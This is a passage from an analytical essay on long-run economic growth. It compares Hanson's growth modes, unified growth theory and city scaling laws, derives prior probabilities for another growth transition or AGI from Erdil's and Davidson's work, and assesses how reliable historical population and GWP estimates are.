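Since y grows faster than x, s climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. A larger a magnifies any difference between x and y, so s climbs faster. The time it takes s to go from 10 to 90 per cent is 4.4/(a × the difference between the two growth rates). With Hanson's estimates, that gives:

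| Switch | a | Years for s to go from 10 to 90 per cent | The same time in doublings of the new mode | Combined output when x = y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 2.4 | about 2,400 | 2.7 | 1.33 times x |
| Farming to industry | 0.094 | about 430 | 68 | about 1,600 times x |

The industrial switch is faster in calendar years but more gradual relative to the growth rates involved. It takes almost half the doubling time of farming, whereas the farming switch takes about 1 per cent of the doubling time of hunting.

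The last column shows how Hanson's modes replace or complement each other. When hunting and farming are equally large, together they produce only a third more than either would alone, because they compete for the same land and labour. Industry and farming complement each other, because better farming frees workers for factories, and factories supply farms with machines and fertiliser.

But a factor of 1,600 is hard to take literally. It would mean the farming and industrial economies of 2020 each produced less than a thousandth of actual world output on its own. Hanson admits that much of today's non-farming economy has to count as part of the "old" mode for the date of 2020 to make sense. In his preferred model, the world is still in the middle of the industrial switch, which started around 1800 and won't be nearly complete until the 2230s. The world economy has never grown at the industrial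 mode's own rate of about 12 per cent a year. The fit therefore describes two phases and a long, unfinished transition, with the third phase's rate inferred from the bend in the curve.

Hanson checked both models with a hindcast, fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with later data. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. The preferred model's doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, was almost the same as in the fit to the full data, but its date for industry overtaking farming moved from 2020 to 2060. Both models have overestimated growth since 2000. World output roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the sum of exponentials implies growth of about 2.4-fold and the preferred model about 2.7-fold.

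### How the Malthusian state can disappear

Hanson's equations describe the switches but don't explain what kept growth slow before them. He suggests that a faster mode might be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Unified growth theory, which uses one set of equations for both the long stagnation and modern growth, derives a minimum of this kind.

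*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) starts with a Malthusian regime like the one in Kremer's model. Income per person stays about the same, while the growing population gradually speeds up technological progress.

For a long time the faster progress doesn't change how parents bring up their children, because work changes so little that a farmer's son can still use the skills his father taught him. Once technology changes fast enough, those skills lose value and schooling becomes worthwhile. Galor and Weil write that progress creates a "disequilibrium" that raises the return to education. Educated people then improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable still.

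A small example with invented numbers shows why this loop can produce a sudden change. Let g be technological progress in per cent per generation, and let L be the part of it that comes from the size of the population alone. Parents pay for schooling, e, only when progress is above 4 per cent, and schooling can add up to 10 percentage points to progress in the next generation:

e = g − 4 if g is above 4, otherwise 0

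next g = L + 10e/(e + 2)

If L is 3.9, nobody pays for schooling and g, the rate of progress, stays at 3.9 per cent. If the population grows by 5 per cent, so that L is 4.1, parents buy a little schooling. The rate of progress then rises from 4.1 per cent to 4.6, 6.3, 9.5 and 11.4 per cent in the following generations, and settles at about 12 per cent. This small increase in population triples the rate of progress in roughly a century.

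Before the threshold, the low state was stable, since a little extra schooling in one generation would have faded away. Above the threshold, the low state no longer exists, so the economy can settle only in the high state. This is a phase transition in a fairly strict sense. Population size is the control parameter, and schooling or the rate of progress can serve as the order parameter. The transition is abrupt, like freezing, because the order parameter jumps.

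The example also has a counterpart to supercooled water, which can stay liquid below 0 °C until something triggers freezing. When L is between about 0.9 and 4, both states are stable, and the economy stays in whichever one it is already in. A country that has made the switch would therefore not return to stagnation if its population fell by half. The main difference from water, which needs outside cooling, is that the economy reaches the transition by itself, because population grows in the Malthusian regime until the stagnant state disappears. *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth*, an account of the theory, calls the escape from stagnation an "inevitable by-product" of the interaction between population and technology.

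In Galor and Weil's model, as in Kremer's fuller model, families first grow as income rises and later shrink. Galor and Weil call the period of growing families the post-Malthusian regime. Smaller families end the feedback loop in Kremer's model, but in Galor and Weil's model education drives progress by then, so progress continues even if population growth becomes slow or negative.

The theory fits the growth-mode picture less closely before the switch. In the Malthusian regime, progress speeds up slightly with every increase in population, so the early part of the curve is closer to a slow hyperbola than to Hanson's exponential. The timing of schooling is also a problem for the theory. England made school compulsory only in 1880, about a century after its first cotton mills, so formal education can't have started industrialization there, although literacy and apprenticeships may have contributed.

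### Cities that need innovations ever more often

The switches in Hanson's model happen between steady phases. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, propose a model in which growth accelerates within each phase and an innovation then resets it. They collected data on cities in the United States, Europe and China and compared each quantity, Y, with the city's population, N:

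Y = Y₀N^β

Y₀ is a constant. For roads, cables and petrol stations, β was around 0.8, so a city twice as large needed only about 75 per cent more of them. For wages, patents and other products of social contact, β was between about 1.1 and 1.3. For American wages it was 1.12, so people in a city twice as large earned about 9 per cent more each. Serious crime and new AIDS cases also grew faster than population.

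Suppose that a city spends its resources on maintaining the people it has, at a cost of R each per year, and on adding new ones, at a cost of E each. Then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, upkeep eventually takes all of the city's resources and the city stops growing. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and the city is already large enough to cover its upkeep, growth accelerates and the population would become infinite at a finite date. For a rich city the upkeep term is small, and the equation is close to the growth law with ε = β − 1.

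No city has infinite resources, so this growth cannot continue until that date. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that the city stagnates and collapses unless a major innovation changes its circumstances and starts a new cycle. Each new cycle begins with a larger population N, and the time to a singularity is roughly proportional to N^(−(β−1)), so the next innovation has to come sooner. They estimate that a cycle can last a few decades at most in a city of a million people. New York's population growth rate shows bursts of acceleration separated by brief slowdowns, and the formula fits the bursts well with β = 1.09.

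With so small an exponent, however, the intervals shrink very slowly. A city would have to become about 2,200 times larger before its cycles were half as long. Even so, the resets only postpone the singularity. If the first cycle lasts 50 years and the population doubles in each one, all the cycles together last about 830 years, and the city would need infinitely many innovations in that time. This assumes that innovations don't change Y₀, R and E. Bettencourt and colleagues allow them to change, and an innovation that increased the resources needed for upkeep or expansion could lengthen the next cycle.

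The equation also relies on values of β that come mostly from comparing different cities at one date, which doesn't show that a single city follows the same curve as it grows. People may move to a large city because wages are already high there, in which case the city grows at the expense of other places.

Newer data give the model mixed support. The equation implies that when β is 1.09, a city ten times larger than another should have a percentage growth rate at least 23 per cent higher. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026), in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, tracked cities worldwide from 1975 to 2025 with satellite images, and American cities from 1850 to 2020 with census records. Large cities grew fastest while a country was starting to urbanize, but cities of all sizes later grew at similar rates. Local influences could hide a modest advantage, but the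 model gives no reason for it to fade as a country becomes more urban.

### Is a phase more than a name for an epoch?

A period of history is a distinct phase, rather than just a stretch with its own average growth rate, if something holds the growth rate near one value until a condition changes. There is a fairly good case that farming began such a phase. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that total food is roughly the food people find plus the food they make. Found food hardly grows, while made food can grow steadily from almost nothing, and once it is the larger part, the growth rate of the total changes quickly. This would happen even if farmers never made a sudden breakthrough.

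A similar account of industry requires a small part of the old economy that was already growing at the new rate. Hanson suggests science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. He considers this only weak evidence, and the growth rate depends a good deal on the measure. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so someone could find a match with a doubling time of 6 to 15 years by choosing the right series.

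Garfinkel finds a phase-transition reading of the industrial revolution plausible, although he doubts that history gives much reason to expect another explosion. In the discussion of his essay, he says that if growth was not hyperbolic, the most likely alternative is less regular than Hanson's exponentials. Growth may have varied within each era, with only a rough upper limit on its rate. A phase would then be a range of possible growth rates, and a transition would raise the limit. This would be harder to detect than a change from one steady rate to another, because growth in a fast century under the old limit could be similar to growth in a slow century under the new one.

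The small number of cases is a more serious problem than the shape of any one of them. Two transitions are enough to show that growth rates can change enormously, which counts against any model with one constant rate for all of history, but they don't show that the transitions belong to a series. Aluminium vapour turns to liquid at about 2,740 K, freezes at 933 K and becomes superconducting at 1.2 K. All three changes are phase transitions controlled by temperature, but knowing the first two temperatures doesn't help to predict the third.

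Defenders of phases sometimes add earlier transitions, such as the origin of life and the Cambrian explosion. Hanson includes the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size has doubled about every 34 million years, as a mode before hunting. These additions measure something other than output, and nobody knows how many doublings of brain size should count as one doubling of output. *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but concedes that there are no very strong reasons for growth modes to follow a pattern.

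Roodman, who built the hyperbolic model with lasting shocks, is open to the idea that growth accelerated in episodes. But he says he has seen no simple theory of them, meaning a few differential equations whose solutions alternate between steady growth and bursts. Unified growth theory produces only one burst. It has no third state after the switch to education, so a modeller who wants another transition has to add another threshold.

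The gradual start of industrialization is also hard to reconcile with distinct phases. A series of sharp national transitions could add up to a smooth global one, since Britain and the Netherlands changed first, followed by the rest of Europe, Japan and others. That probably helps explain Hanson's 430-year switch, but it would require a sharp change within the first countries to industrialize. British output grew by about 0.6 per cent a year from 1476 to 1781, already eight times the rate of Hanson's farming mode, and then by about 2 per cent a year until the early twentieth century. Some of the earlier growth was recovery from the plague, but Britain was growing unusually fast even after allowing for that.

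British growth also did not settle at a steady rate after the switch. Income per person roughly doubled between 1800 and 1900, then grew fivefold between 1900 and 2000. If the nineteenth century counts as part of the transition, the transition lasted several generations in a single country. This looks more like continuous acceleration than an abrupt change of phase, at least until growth stopped accelerating in the later twentieth century.

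Differences between countries are harder to explain with a smooth hyperbola. If population drives progress, rapid growth should have begun in China or India, but it began in Britain, which had about a thirtieth of China's population in 1800. In a phase model, the new mode can start in one place, for reasons that may have been partly local, and spread from there. Unified growth theory can't use this explanation as easily, because its own control parameter is population. *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth* traces differences in timing partly to geography, and Galor argues more generally that forces from the distant past are central to uneven development. In the model, such differences give each country its own threshold. They could well be real, but if economists infer each threshold from the date the country industrialized, the theory will fit every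 country whether or not it is true.

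## How can the prior probability of another transition be estimated?

Two past transitions are too few to establish a pattern, but a forecaster can still use them to estimate the prior probability of a third, meaning its probability before considering evidence about AI or other possible causes. The estimate depends heavily on what the forecaster assumes the phases have in common.

### Hanson's forecast

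Hanson assumed that each new mode speeds up growth by a similar factor and lasts for a similar number of doublings of world output. He then used the values from past modes as samples of what the next one might be like.

He estimated the next doubling time by dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the two earlier speedups in his preferred model, about 250-fold and 140-fold. The result would be 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. A third sample, from the step between the growth of animal brains and hunting, gives 2.1 weeks. The close agreement depends on the choice of model, since his sum-of-exponentials model gives samples from about 18 days to four years.

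The date is harder to estimate. If the industrial mode added as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. So Hanson also counted doublings only from 2020, when industry becomes the larger part of the economy in his model. At 6.3 years per doubling, 7.6 doublings would end in 2067 and 8.9 in 2075. But the world economy has never grown that fast. At its actual doubling time of about 20 years, the same numbers of doublings would end in the 2170s or 2190s.

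Hanson's illustrative transition first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. Even a much slower mode would be short by historical standards, since twenty doublings at two years each would multiply output a millionfold in only 40 years.

Hanson's forecast changed as he revised his model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a faster growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000 he had lengthened the horizon to a century and shortened the doubling time to days, and wrote that history only "weakly suggests" this. His later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, predicts a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

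### Doublings as a clock

In *Phase transitions and AGI* (2022), an entry in an essay contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, Ege Erdil used the same history to derive a probability distribution instead of sample dates with no probabilities attached. He took 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming from Hanson's paper, and estimated about 10 doublings so far for the industrial phase.

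In Erdil's preferred model, a phase has the same chance of ending during each doubling, however long it has already lasted. If λ is the rate at which phases end, the chance that one lasts more than D doublings is e^(−λD). Because λ is unknown, it needs its own prior. Erdil used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for expressing ignorance, which here is proportional to 1/λ. It gives equal weight to every tenfold range of λ, such as 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 1.

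The next step is to multiply this prior by the probability of the history for each λ. Each completed phase contributes λe^(−λD), and the unfinished one contributes e^(−10λ), because all we know is that it has lasted at least that long:

(1/λ) · λe^(−8.9λ) · λe^(−7.5λ) · e^(−10λ) = λe^(−26.4λ)

This is the relative weight of each λ after counting the history. The chance of x more doublings is the average of e^(−λx) under these weights. Since the integral of λe^(−sλ) over all positive λ is 1/s², the average is

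chance of lasting x more doublings = (26.4/(26.4 + x))²

The formula gives 86 per cent for two more doublings, so the chance of an end within that time is about 14 per cent. It falls to one half at x = 26.4 × (√2 − 1), or about 11 more doublings. If each doubling takes 20 years, the median time to a transition is about 220 years, and the chance of a transition within a century is 29 per cent.

Two endings in 26.4 doublings give an estimated rate of about 7.6 per cent per doubling. If this rate were known exactly, the median wait would be 9 doublings. Uncertainty about the rate adds two more doublings, because the true rate could be much smaller. Erdil also mentions a simpler estimate of 10 per cent per doubling, which gives a median of about 7.

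### Why a different distribution gives 175 doublings

Erdil ran a second version with a Pareto distribution, in which very long phases are much more common. Here the chance that D + 1 is larger than y is y^(−α), where α is unknown. The logarithm of D + 1 then follows the exponential model, so the calculation is the same except that it uses logarithms. The total of 26.4 becomes ln 9.9 + ln 8.5 + ln 11 = 6.83, and

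chance of lasting x more doublings = (6.83/(6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

The median is again 0.414 times the total, but now on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm rises by 2.83, which multiplies the 11 doublings so far by about 17, so the median is about 175 more doublings.

| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an end within two doublings | 14% | 5% |
| Chance of an end within five doublings | 29% | 10% |
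| Median number of further doublings | 11 | 175 |
| One chance in four of more than | 26 | about 10,000 |

The age of the present phase affects the estimate differently in the two models. In the exponential model, if we know λ, a phase that has lasted ten doublings is as likely to end in the next doubling as a new one. In the Pareto model, the risk per doubling is α/(D + 1), so it falls as the phase gets older. For a typical α of 0.29, the risk is below 3 per cent after ten doublings and about half that after twenty.

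Erdil preferred the exponential model because a doubling is already a logarithmic unit. Another 175 doublings would multiply world output by about 5 × 10^52, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. This is a good reason to doubt the Pareto model's long tail, but a weaker reason to doubt its 5 per cent probability for the next two doublings, because physical limits have little bearing on the next 40 years.

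A forecaster who can't choose between the models could give each half the weight. The chance of an end within two doublings is then 9 per cent, and the median is about 24 doublings, far below the midpoint between 11 and 175. The data should in principle adjust the weights, but Jeffreys priors make this difficult. The integral of 1/λ over all values is infinite, so the prior's scale is arbitrary, and so is any comparison of how well the two models predicted the past.

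### What a median of two doublings would require

A forecaster whose median time to the next transition is two doublings gives even odds of a transition within that time. In the exponential model, the prior odds are about 1 to 6 (0.14 to 0.86). Raising these to even odds requires a Bayes factor of about 6, so our observations must be about six times as probable if a transition comes within two doublings as they are if it comes later or never. With the Pareto prior, the factor would have to be about 20.

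Erdil thought the evidence at the time fell far short of a factor of 6. He agreed that the state of AI looked most like what one would expect two to five doublings before a transition, but argued that other forecasters had left out the low prior. His example was Bio Anchors, a forecast that compares the computing used to train AI systems with the computing done by brains and by evolution. It gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance by 2055, which was less than two doublings away.

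A factor of 6 isn't large in itself. An observation would provide it if it had a 60 per cent chance given a transition within two doublings and a 10 per cent chance given a later one. Such an observation is hard to find because "later" includes a transition in three or four doublings, and AI today might look much the same in that case. Suppose the evidence proved that a transition will come within five doublings but didn't indicate when. The chance of a transition within two would be 13.6/29.3, or 46 per cent, and the median would still be slightly above two doublings. So on this prior, a median of two requires near certainty that a transition will come in the next century, or evidence that favours the earlier part of the century.

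A median of five doublings requires a factor of only about 2.4. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, puts the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. It defines explosive growth as world output at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year, which is stricter than a change of phase. If the two events were the same, the exponential prior would give a probability of 24 per cent, and the odds would have to rise by a factor of about 3 to become even. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence because the prediction applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

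### Changing the phases and the clock

With n completed phases and S doublings in all phases together, including the present one, the exponential model gives

chance of lasting x more doublings = (S/(S + x))^n

This makes it easy to see which of the inputs matter.

| Assumption | n | S | Median further doublings | Chance of an end within two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's figures | 2 | 26.4 | 11 | 14% |
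| Hunting counts only from 200,000 BC, at the same growth rate | 2 | 18.4 | 8 | 19% |
| Hunting doesn't count | 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 10% |
| Four modes, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials | 3 | 26.7 | 7 | 19% |
| Growth of animal brains counts as a phase of 16 doublings | 3 | 42.4 | 11 | 13% |
| Industry has had 6.7 doublings so far | 2 | 23.1 | 10 | 15% |

The start date of hunting is very uncertain, and Erdil notes that the phase might have been a tenth as long as Hanson assumed. A shorter phase matters only if it changes the number of doublings. If 10,000 people lived in 200,000 BC instead of two million BC, hunting still had about nine doublings, but in less time. The last row uses a common estimate that world output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2020, which is fewer than seven doublings.

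With any of these changes, the chance that the current phase ends within two doublings stays between 10 and 19 per cent. But if the phases are measured in years instead of doublings, the same formula gives almost no chance of a transition soon. Hunting lasted about two million years, farming about 6,700 and industry about 225 so far. The formula then gives a median of about 830,000 more years until the next transition, and a 0.004 per cent chance of one within the next 40 years. Moving the start of hunting to 200,000 BC reduces the median to 84,000 years.

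The clock that counts years can reasonably be rejected, because if two phase lengths came from the same exponential distribution, the chance that one would be at least 300 times as long as the other is less than 1 per cent. Under the same model, the chance of two phases as similar as 8.9 and 7.5 doublings is only about 9 per cent, so phases may vary less than the model assumes. If so, the risk of a transition should rise with age, and a phase that has reached ten doublings would be due to end. Erdil also tried a gamma distribution, which allows the risk to rise, and got fairly similar results. Two phases are too few to show whether their similar lengths in doublings are due to more than chance.

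### Counting years of research

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied a related method to a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had known only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI.

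He started with the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that each year is a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success, and that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/81, so the rule gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036.

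But the same rule would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance in the first ten. If each trial were a month, the chance in the first ten years would be 99 per cent. Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50 per cent with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/Y. In his usual version, after n years of failure,

chance of m more years of failure = (Y + n − 1)/(Y + n + m − 1)

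With Y at 300, the chance of another 16 years of failure is 363/379, so AGI has a 4 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. Like Erdil's formula, this one divides the past by the past plus the future. But Davidson's past includes 299 imaginary years of failure, and the fraction isn't squared, because Davidson counts one imaginary success where Erdil counts two real endings.

The choice of Y matters most, and the evidence for it is weak, as Davidson acknowledges. Eleven ambitious projects in science and technology took a median of 75 years to succeed, but the list excludes projects that failed. Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1/170 per year. If history contains two transformative technological changes, and the chance of one in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, the limit for AGI is about 1/130. Davidson preferred a range from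 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial and when the trials begin. The central estimate rises from 4 per cent to 8 per cent if the trials are years of work by researchers, and to 15 per cent if they are increases in computing power, because both inputs were growing fast. Starting in 5000 BC instead of 1956, because people have always tried to automate their work, cuts the chance to about 0.2 per cent. Davidson thinks that result is misleading, since technology advanced much less in an ancient year than in a modern one.

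A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, proposes counting the people who ask when AGI will come. If their number keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them live during the last doubling, so a typical one should expect to be close to its arrival. This gives an early date almost regardless of the state of research. It also assumes that people can treat themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever ask, which is a much stronger assumption than any in Davidson's formula.

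Davidson combined several clocks and start dates, with a 10 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible. His final estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Erdil put the chance that AI would cause the next transition, if one came within about a century, at 65 per cent. His model gives a 25 per cent chance of a transition within four doublings, or 80 years, so the chance of one caused by AI in that time is about 16 per cent. This is close to Davidson's estimate for 2100, but AGI might arrive without changing growth much. Both Davidson and Erdil also deliberately ignored how capable AI systems have become. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's formula with Y at 300 gives it only a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving in the following ten years, whatever AI systems can do by then.

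### When the growth exponent is uncertain

A forecaster who expects hyperbolic growth can put a prior on the growth exponent, ε, instead of on the length of a phase. If g is the present growth rate, the time to divergence is

T* = 1/(εg)

A long wait therefore means a small ε. T* is longer than t exactly when ε is between 0 and 1/(gt). For large t this is a very narrow strip next to zero, and its probability is roughly its width times π(0), the height of the prior at zero:

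chance that T* is longer than t ≈ π(0)/(gt)

This is a 1/t tail, in which a wait ten times as long is only ten times less likely. Suppose that g is 3 per cent a year and ε is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of waiting longer than t years is then 33/t for t above 33. The median wait is 67 years, but there is a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 333 years and a 1 per cent chance of waiting more than 3,333.

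The average wait is infinite, because the years from 100 to 1,000 add about 77 years to it, those from 1,000 to 10,000 add another 77, and each later tenfold range adds about the same. Erdil's model also gives an infinite average when only one past phase counts, since S/(S + x) also falls as 1/x. With a second phase, it falls as 1/x², fast enough for the average to be finite.

Li and colleagues prove this result for a version of the growth law in which improvements arrive at random times. They illustrate it with a prior on the returns ratio, r, whose middle 90 per cent runs from 0.727 to 2.094, a range that Chan and colleagues cite. Under this prior, r has a 74 per cent chance of being above 1. If it is above 1, the median time to divergence is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7.4 per cent chance of more than ten. Including the 26 per cent chance of no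 divergence raises the median to about 27 months. Li and colleagues stress that these figures only illustrate the calculation and are not evidence for the prior.

The 1/t tail comes entirely from not knowing ε. If ε were known, very long waits would be exponentially rare, even with discoveries arriving at random times. The tail also requires a prior whose density is positive at ε = 0. If the prior in the example rose in proportion to ε instead of being flat, the average wait would be finite, at 67 years. Data can hardly settle which prior is right, since growth with a tiny ε looks exponential for thousands of years. The median wait depends much less on the choice of prior and is more useful for planning.

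### Is steady growth a knife-edge?

Economists call a result a knife-edge when it requires one exact value of a parameter. In the growth law dN/dt = cN^(1+ε), exponential growth is a knife-edge because ε must be exactly zero. Any smooth prior on ε gives that value a probability of zero, but this doesn't by itself show that steady growth must turn into an explosion or a slowdown.

That conclusion depends on the family of equations. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises with N but levels off:

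growth rate of N = gN/(N + K)

Growth is nearly hyperbolic while N is much smaller than K, and nearly exponential at the rate g when N is much larger. This happens for every positive g and K, so steady growth does not require special values of either. Li and colleagues show that levelling off also rules out divergence when improvements arrive at random.

In other cases the coincidence is only hidden. Imagine an economy in which tools make machines and machines make tools:

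dx/dt = ay, dy/dt = bx

Both quantities end up growing exponentially at the rate √(ab) for any positive a and b, but this depends on the assumption that doubling the tools exactly doubles the output of machines. If the output rose as y^1.1 instead, both quantities would diverge in finite time. The model therefore still relies on a special value, an exponent of exactly 1, which the modeller has built into the form of the equation rather than set as a parameter.

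Economic history may have moved from one family to another. In a report on explosive growth for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that falling birth rates caused such a move in the late nineteenth century, because once higher output no longer led to more people, capital and technology alone didn't have increasing returns. The research law then gives steady growth for any positive β, as long as the workforce keeps growing steadily.

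A prior over forms should therefore give some probability to each family before spreading it over the parameters within that family. If half the probability goes to equations that settle into steady growth, and half to the power law with ε spread evenly between −1 and 1, the initial chance of divergence is 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the power law alone. Davidson describes growth in income per person in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. At 2 per cent a year, that is about four doublings. The power law keeps the growth rate within 20 per cent of its starting value over four doublings only if ε is within 0.07 of zero, which has a prior probability of about 7 per cent within that family. If growth really was that steady, it would favour the first family by a factor of up to 15.

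That factor applies only while higher output does not increase the workforce. If companies could turn revenue into AI workers, higher output would again produce more labour, and the steady growth of the last 150 years would be a poor guide to ε.

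## Which historical records could tell the models apart?

Data can shift these prior probabilities only where the models make different predictions. Within a single phase, a slow hyperbola and an exponential are nearly the same curve, so a useful record has to span a transition. It also needs closely spaced measurements during the transition. In Hanson's model, the switch to farming took about 2,400 years and the switch to industry about 430, so points a thousand years apart can't show whether either was sharp. The record's compilers must not have filled gaps by assuming one of the models, such as steady growth between two dates, because the data would then appear to support that model. Several regions should also have gone through the transition independently, so that each provides a separate test.

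No existing record meets all of these conditions.

| Record | Span and spacing | Construction | Main source of error | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 10,000 BC to now, with gaps of 1,000 years before the year 1 | Regional guesses, then censuses | Early figures could be off by 75 per cent or more | Whether growth accelerated at all |
| GWP | One million BC to now, with large gaps | Population times income per person | Incomes before 1820 are mostly assumptions | Hyperbolas and growth modes, mainly since 1820 |
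| English output and wages | Thirteenth century to now, yearly | Farm accounts, trade records and pay books | Nobody knows how many days people worked | How sharp the industrial switch was in one country |
| US patents | 1790 to now, yearly | Official count | Changes in what a patent represents | Recombination models within the industrial era |
| Technology costs | Mostly 10 to 40 years, yearly | Published prices and production figures | Changes in quality, missing failures | Whether single technologies accelerate |
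| Computing, storage and data transmission | Mostly from the nineteenth century, irregular | Best device at each date | Few early points | A hyperbola against a sudden break |

### World population

Most long population series derive from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) traces the borrowings. Kremer took most of his figures from the atlas, and the economic historian Angus Maddison used it to fill gaps. The HYDE 3.2 database, described in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017), is nearly identical to the atlas before the mid-twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones relied on much older work and joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky". For the time before 10,000 BC, they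 reasoned partly from the density of modern gorillas.

The agreement among these series is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. One dissenting estimate, by Blaxter in 1986, puts the population around 5000 BC at 40 million instead of the usual 5 million. In Kremer's figures, population growth sped up from 0.005 per cent a year in the five millennia before that date to 0.07 per cent in the five millennia after it. Changing only the 5000 BC figure to 40 million turns this acceleration into a slowdown, from 0.046 to 0.029 per cent a year.

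The HYDE team puts the error in population estimates at 10 per cent for 1800, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 95 per cent for 10,000 BC, and also gives a range twice as wide. These percentages are based partly on the team's judgement. Applied to Kremer's figures, the narrower range allows average growth between the year 1 and 1700 to be from 0.025 to 0.17 per cent a year. The low end is below the 0.037 per cent that Kremer reports for the ten millennia before. The true uncertainty about growth is probably smaller, because someone who guesses too high for one date is likely to guess too high for the next.

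The wide spacing of the data points is also a problem. According to *A historical land use data set for the Holocene* (2016), HYDE has one figure per thousand years before the year 1 and one per century from then until 1700, so Hanson's switch to farming would cover two or three points. Some compilers also filled gaps with a model. The demographer John Durand graded the estimates in another well-known series, by Colin Clark, and found that most came from assumed growth rates.

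### How much of ancient output is an assumption

Estimates of GWP before 1820 also rely mostly on population data, multiplied by an estimate of income per person, which nobody recorded. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, found that between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He used this relation to infer earlier incomes from population growth.

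A rough version of the calculation for the year 1 starts with an income of about $340 per person, the level for a population that isn't growing. The population was growing by about 0.055 per cent a year at the time, which adds $64 and makes $404. Multiplying by 170 million people gives a GWP of about $69 billion.

De Long's preferred series cuts early incomes to about a quarter to allow for goods that people couldn't buy before 1800, which leaves $109 per person and $18.5 billion in total in the year 1. His third series holds income at $115 per person at every date before 1500. From the year 1 to 2000, output grows about 2,200-fold in the preferred series and about 560-fold in the series without the correction for new goods, while the population grows 37-fold.

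These choices make some tests circular. In the third series, output and population both grow exactly 2.5-fold between the years 1 and 1500, because output is population in another unit. In the other two, testing whether early growth accelerated mostly means testing the population guesses again. None of the three series can test the Malthusian link between income and population growth, because De Long assumed that link to build them. Newberry concludes that population has gone through two transitions and income per person only one, but a rule that keeps early incomes near subsistence makes the income result almost inevitable.

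Errors in population also affect De Long's output estimates twice, through the number of people and through the income inferred from population growth. Kremer's list has 360 million people in 1200, 1250 and 1300. De Long's rule turns this lack of growth into a 19 per cent fall in world output between 1100 and 1300, even though population grew over that whole period. The rule can even get the direction of income wrong, because it treats a shrinking population as a sign of poverty. When the Black Death killed almost half the people of England, incomes there rose by about a third within a few years, according to Our World in Data.

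Later arguments often omit these difficulties. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists doubling times since the year 1 from De Long's output estimates, and they shrink from 1,000 years to 15. The first three doublings, up to 1765, depend on inferred incomes, and the blogger admits in a comment to not knowing how De Long produced the numbers. De Long wrote in the introduction to Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint that his thinking on a number of issues had changed.

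The main alternative is the Maddison Project's database of income and population, which *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) extends to 169 countries and the years 1 to 2022. Maddison's original figures range from official statistics to what Equitable Growth's *Must-read* calls "guess estimates". Where he lacked data for 1500 to 1820, he assumed no growth in income per person in Asia and Africa, 0.1 per cent a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and 0.2 per cent in western Europe. Joining these assumed rates to measured growth in 1820 produces a bend that looks just like the start of a new growth mode.

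GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024), an announcement from the research centre that maintains the database, reports that the world economy only started to accelerate after 1820. The new version of the database also has estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before industrialization. But recent work on Europe suggests more gradual growth between 1000 and 1800 than Maddison proposed, so better data have so far made the industrial switch look slower.

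### England before and during industrialization

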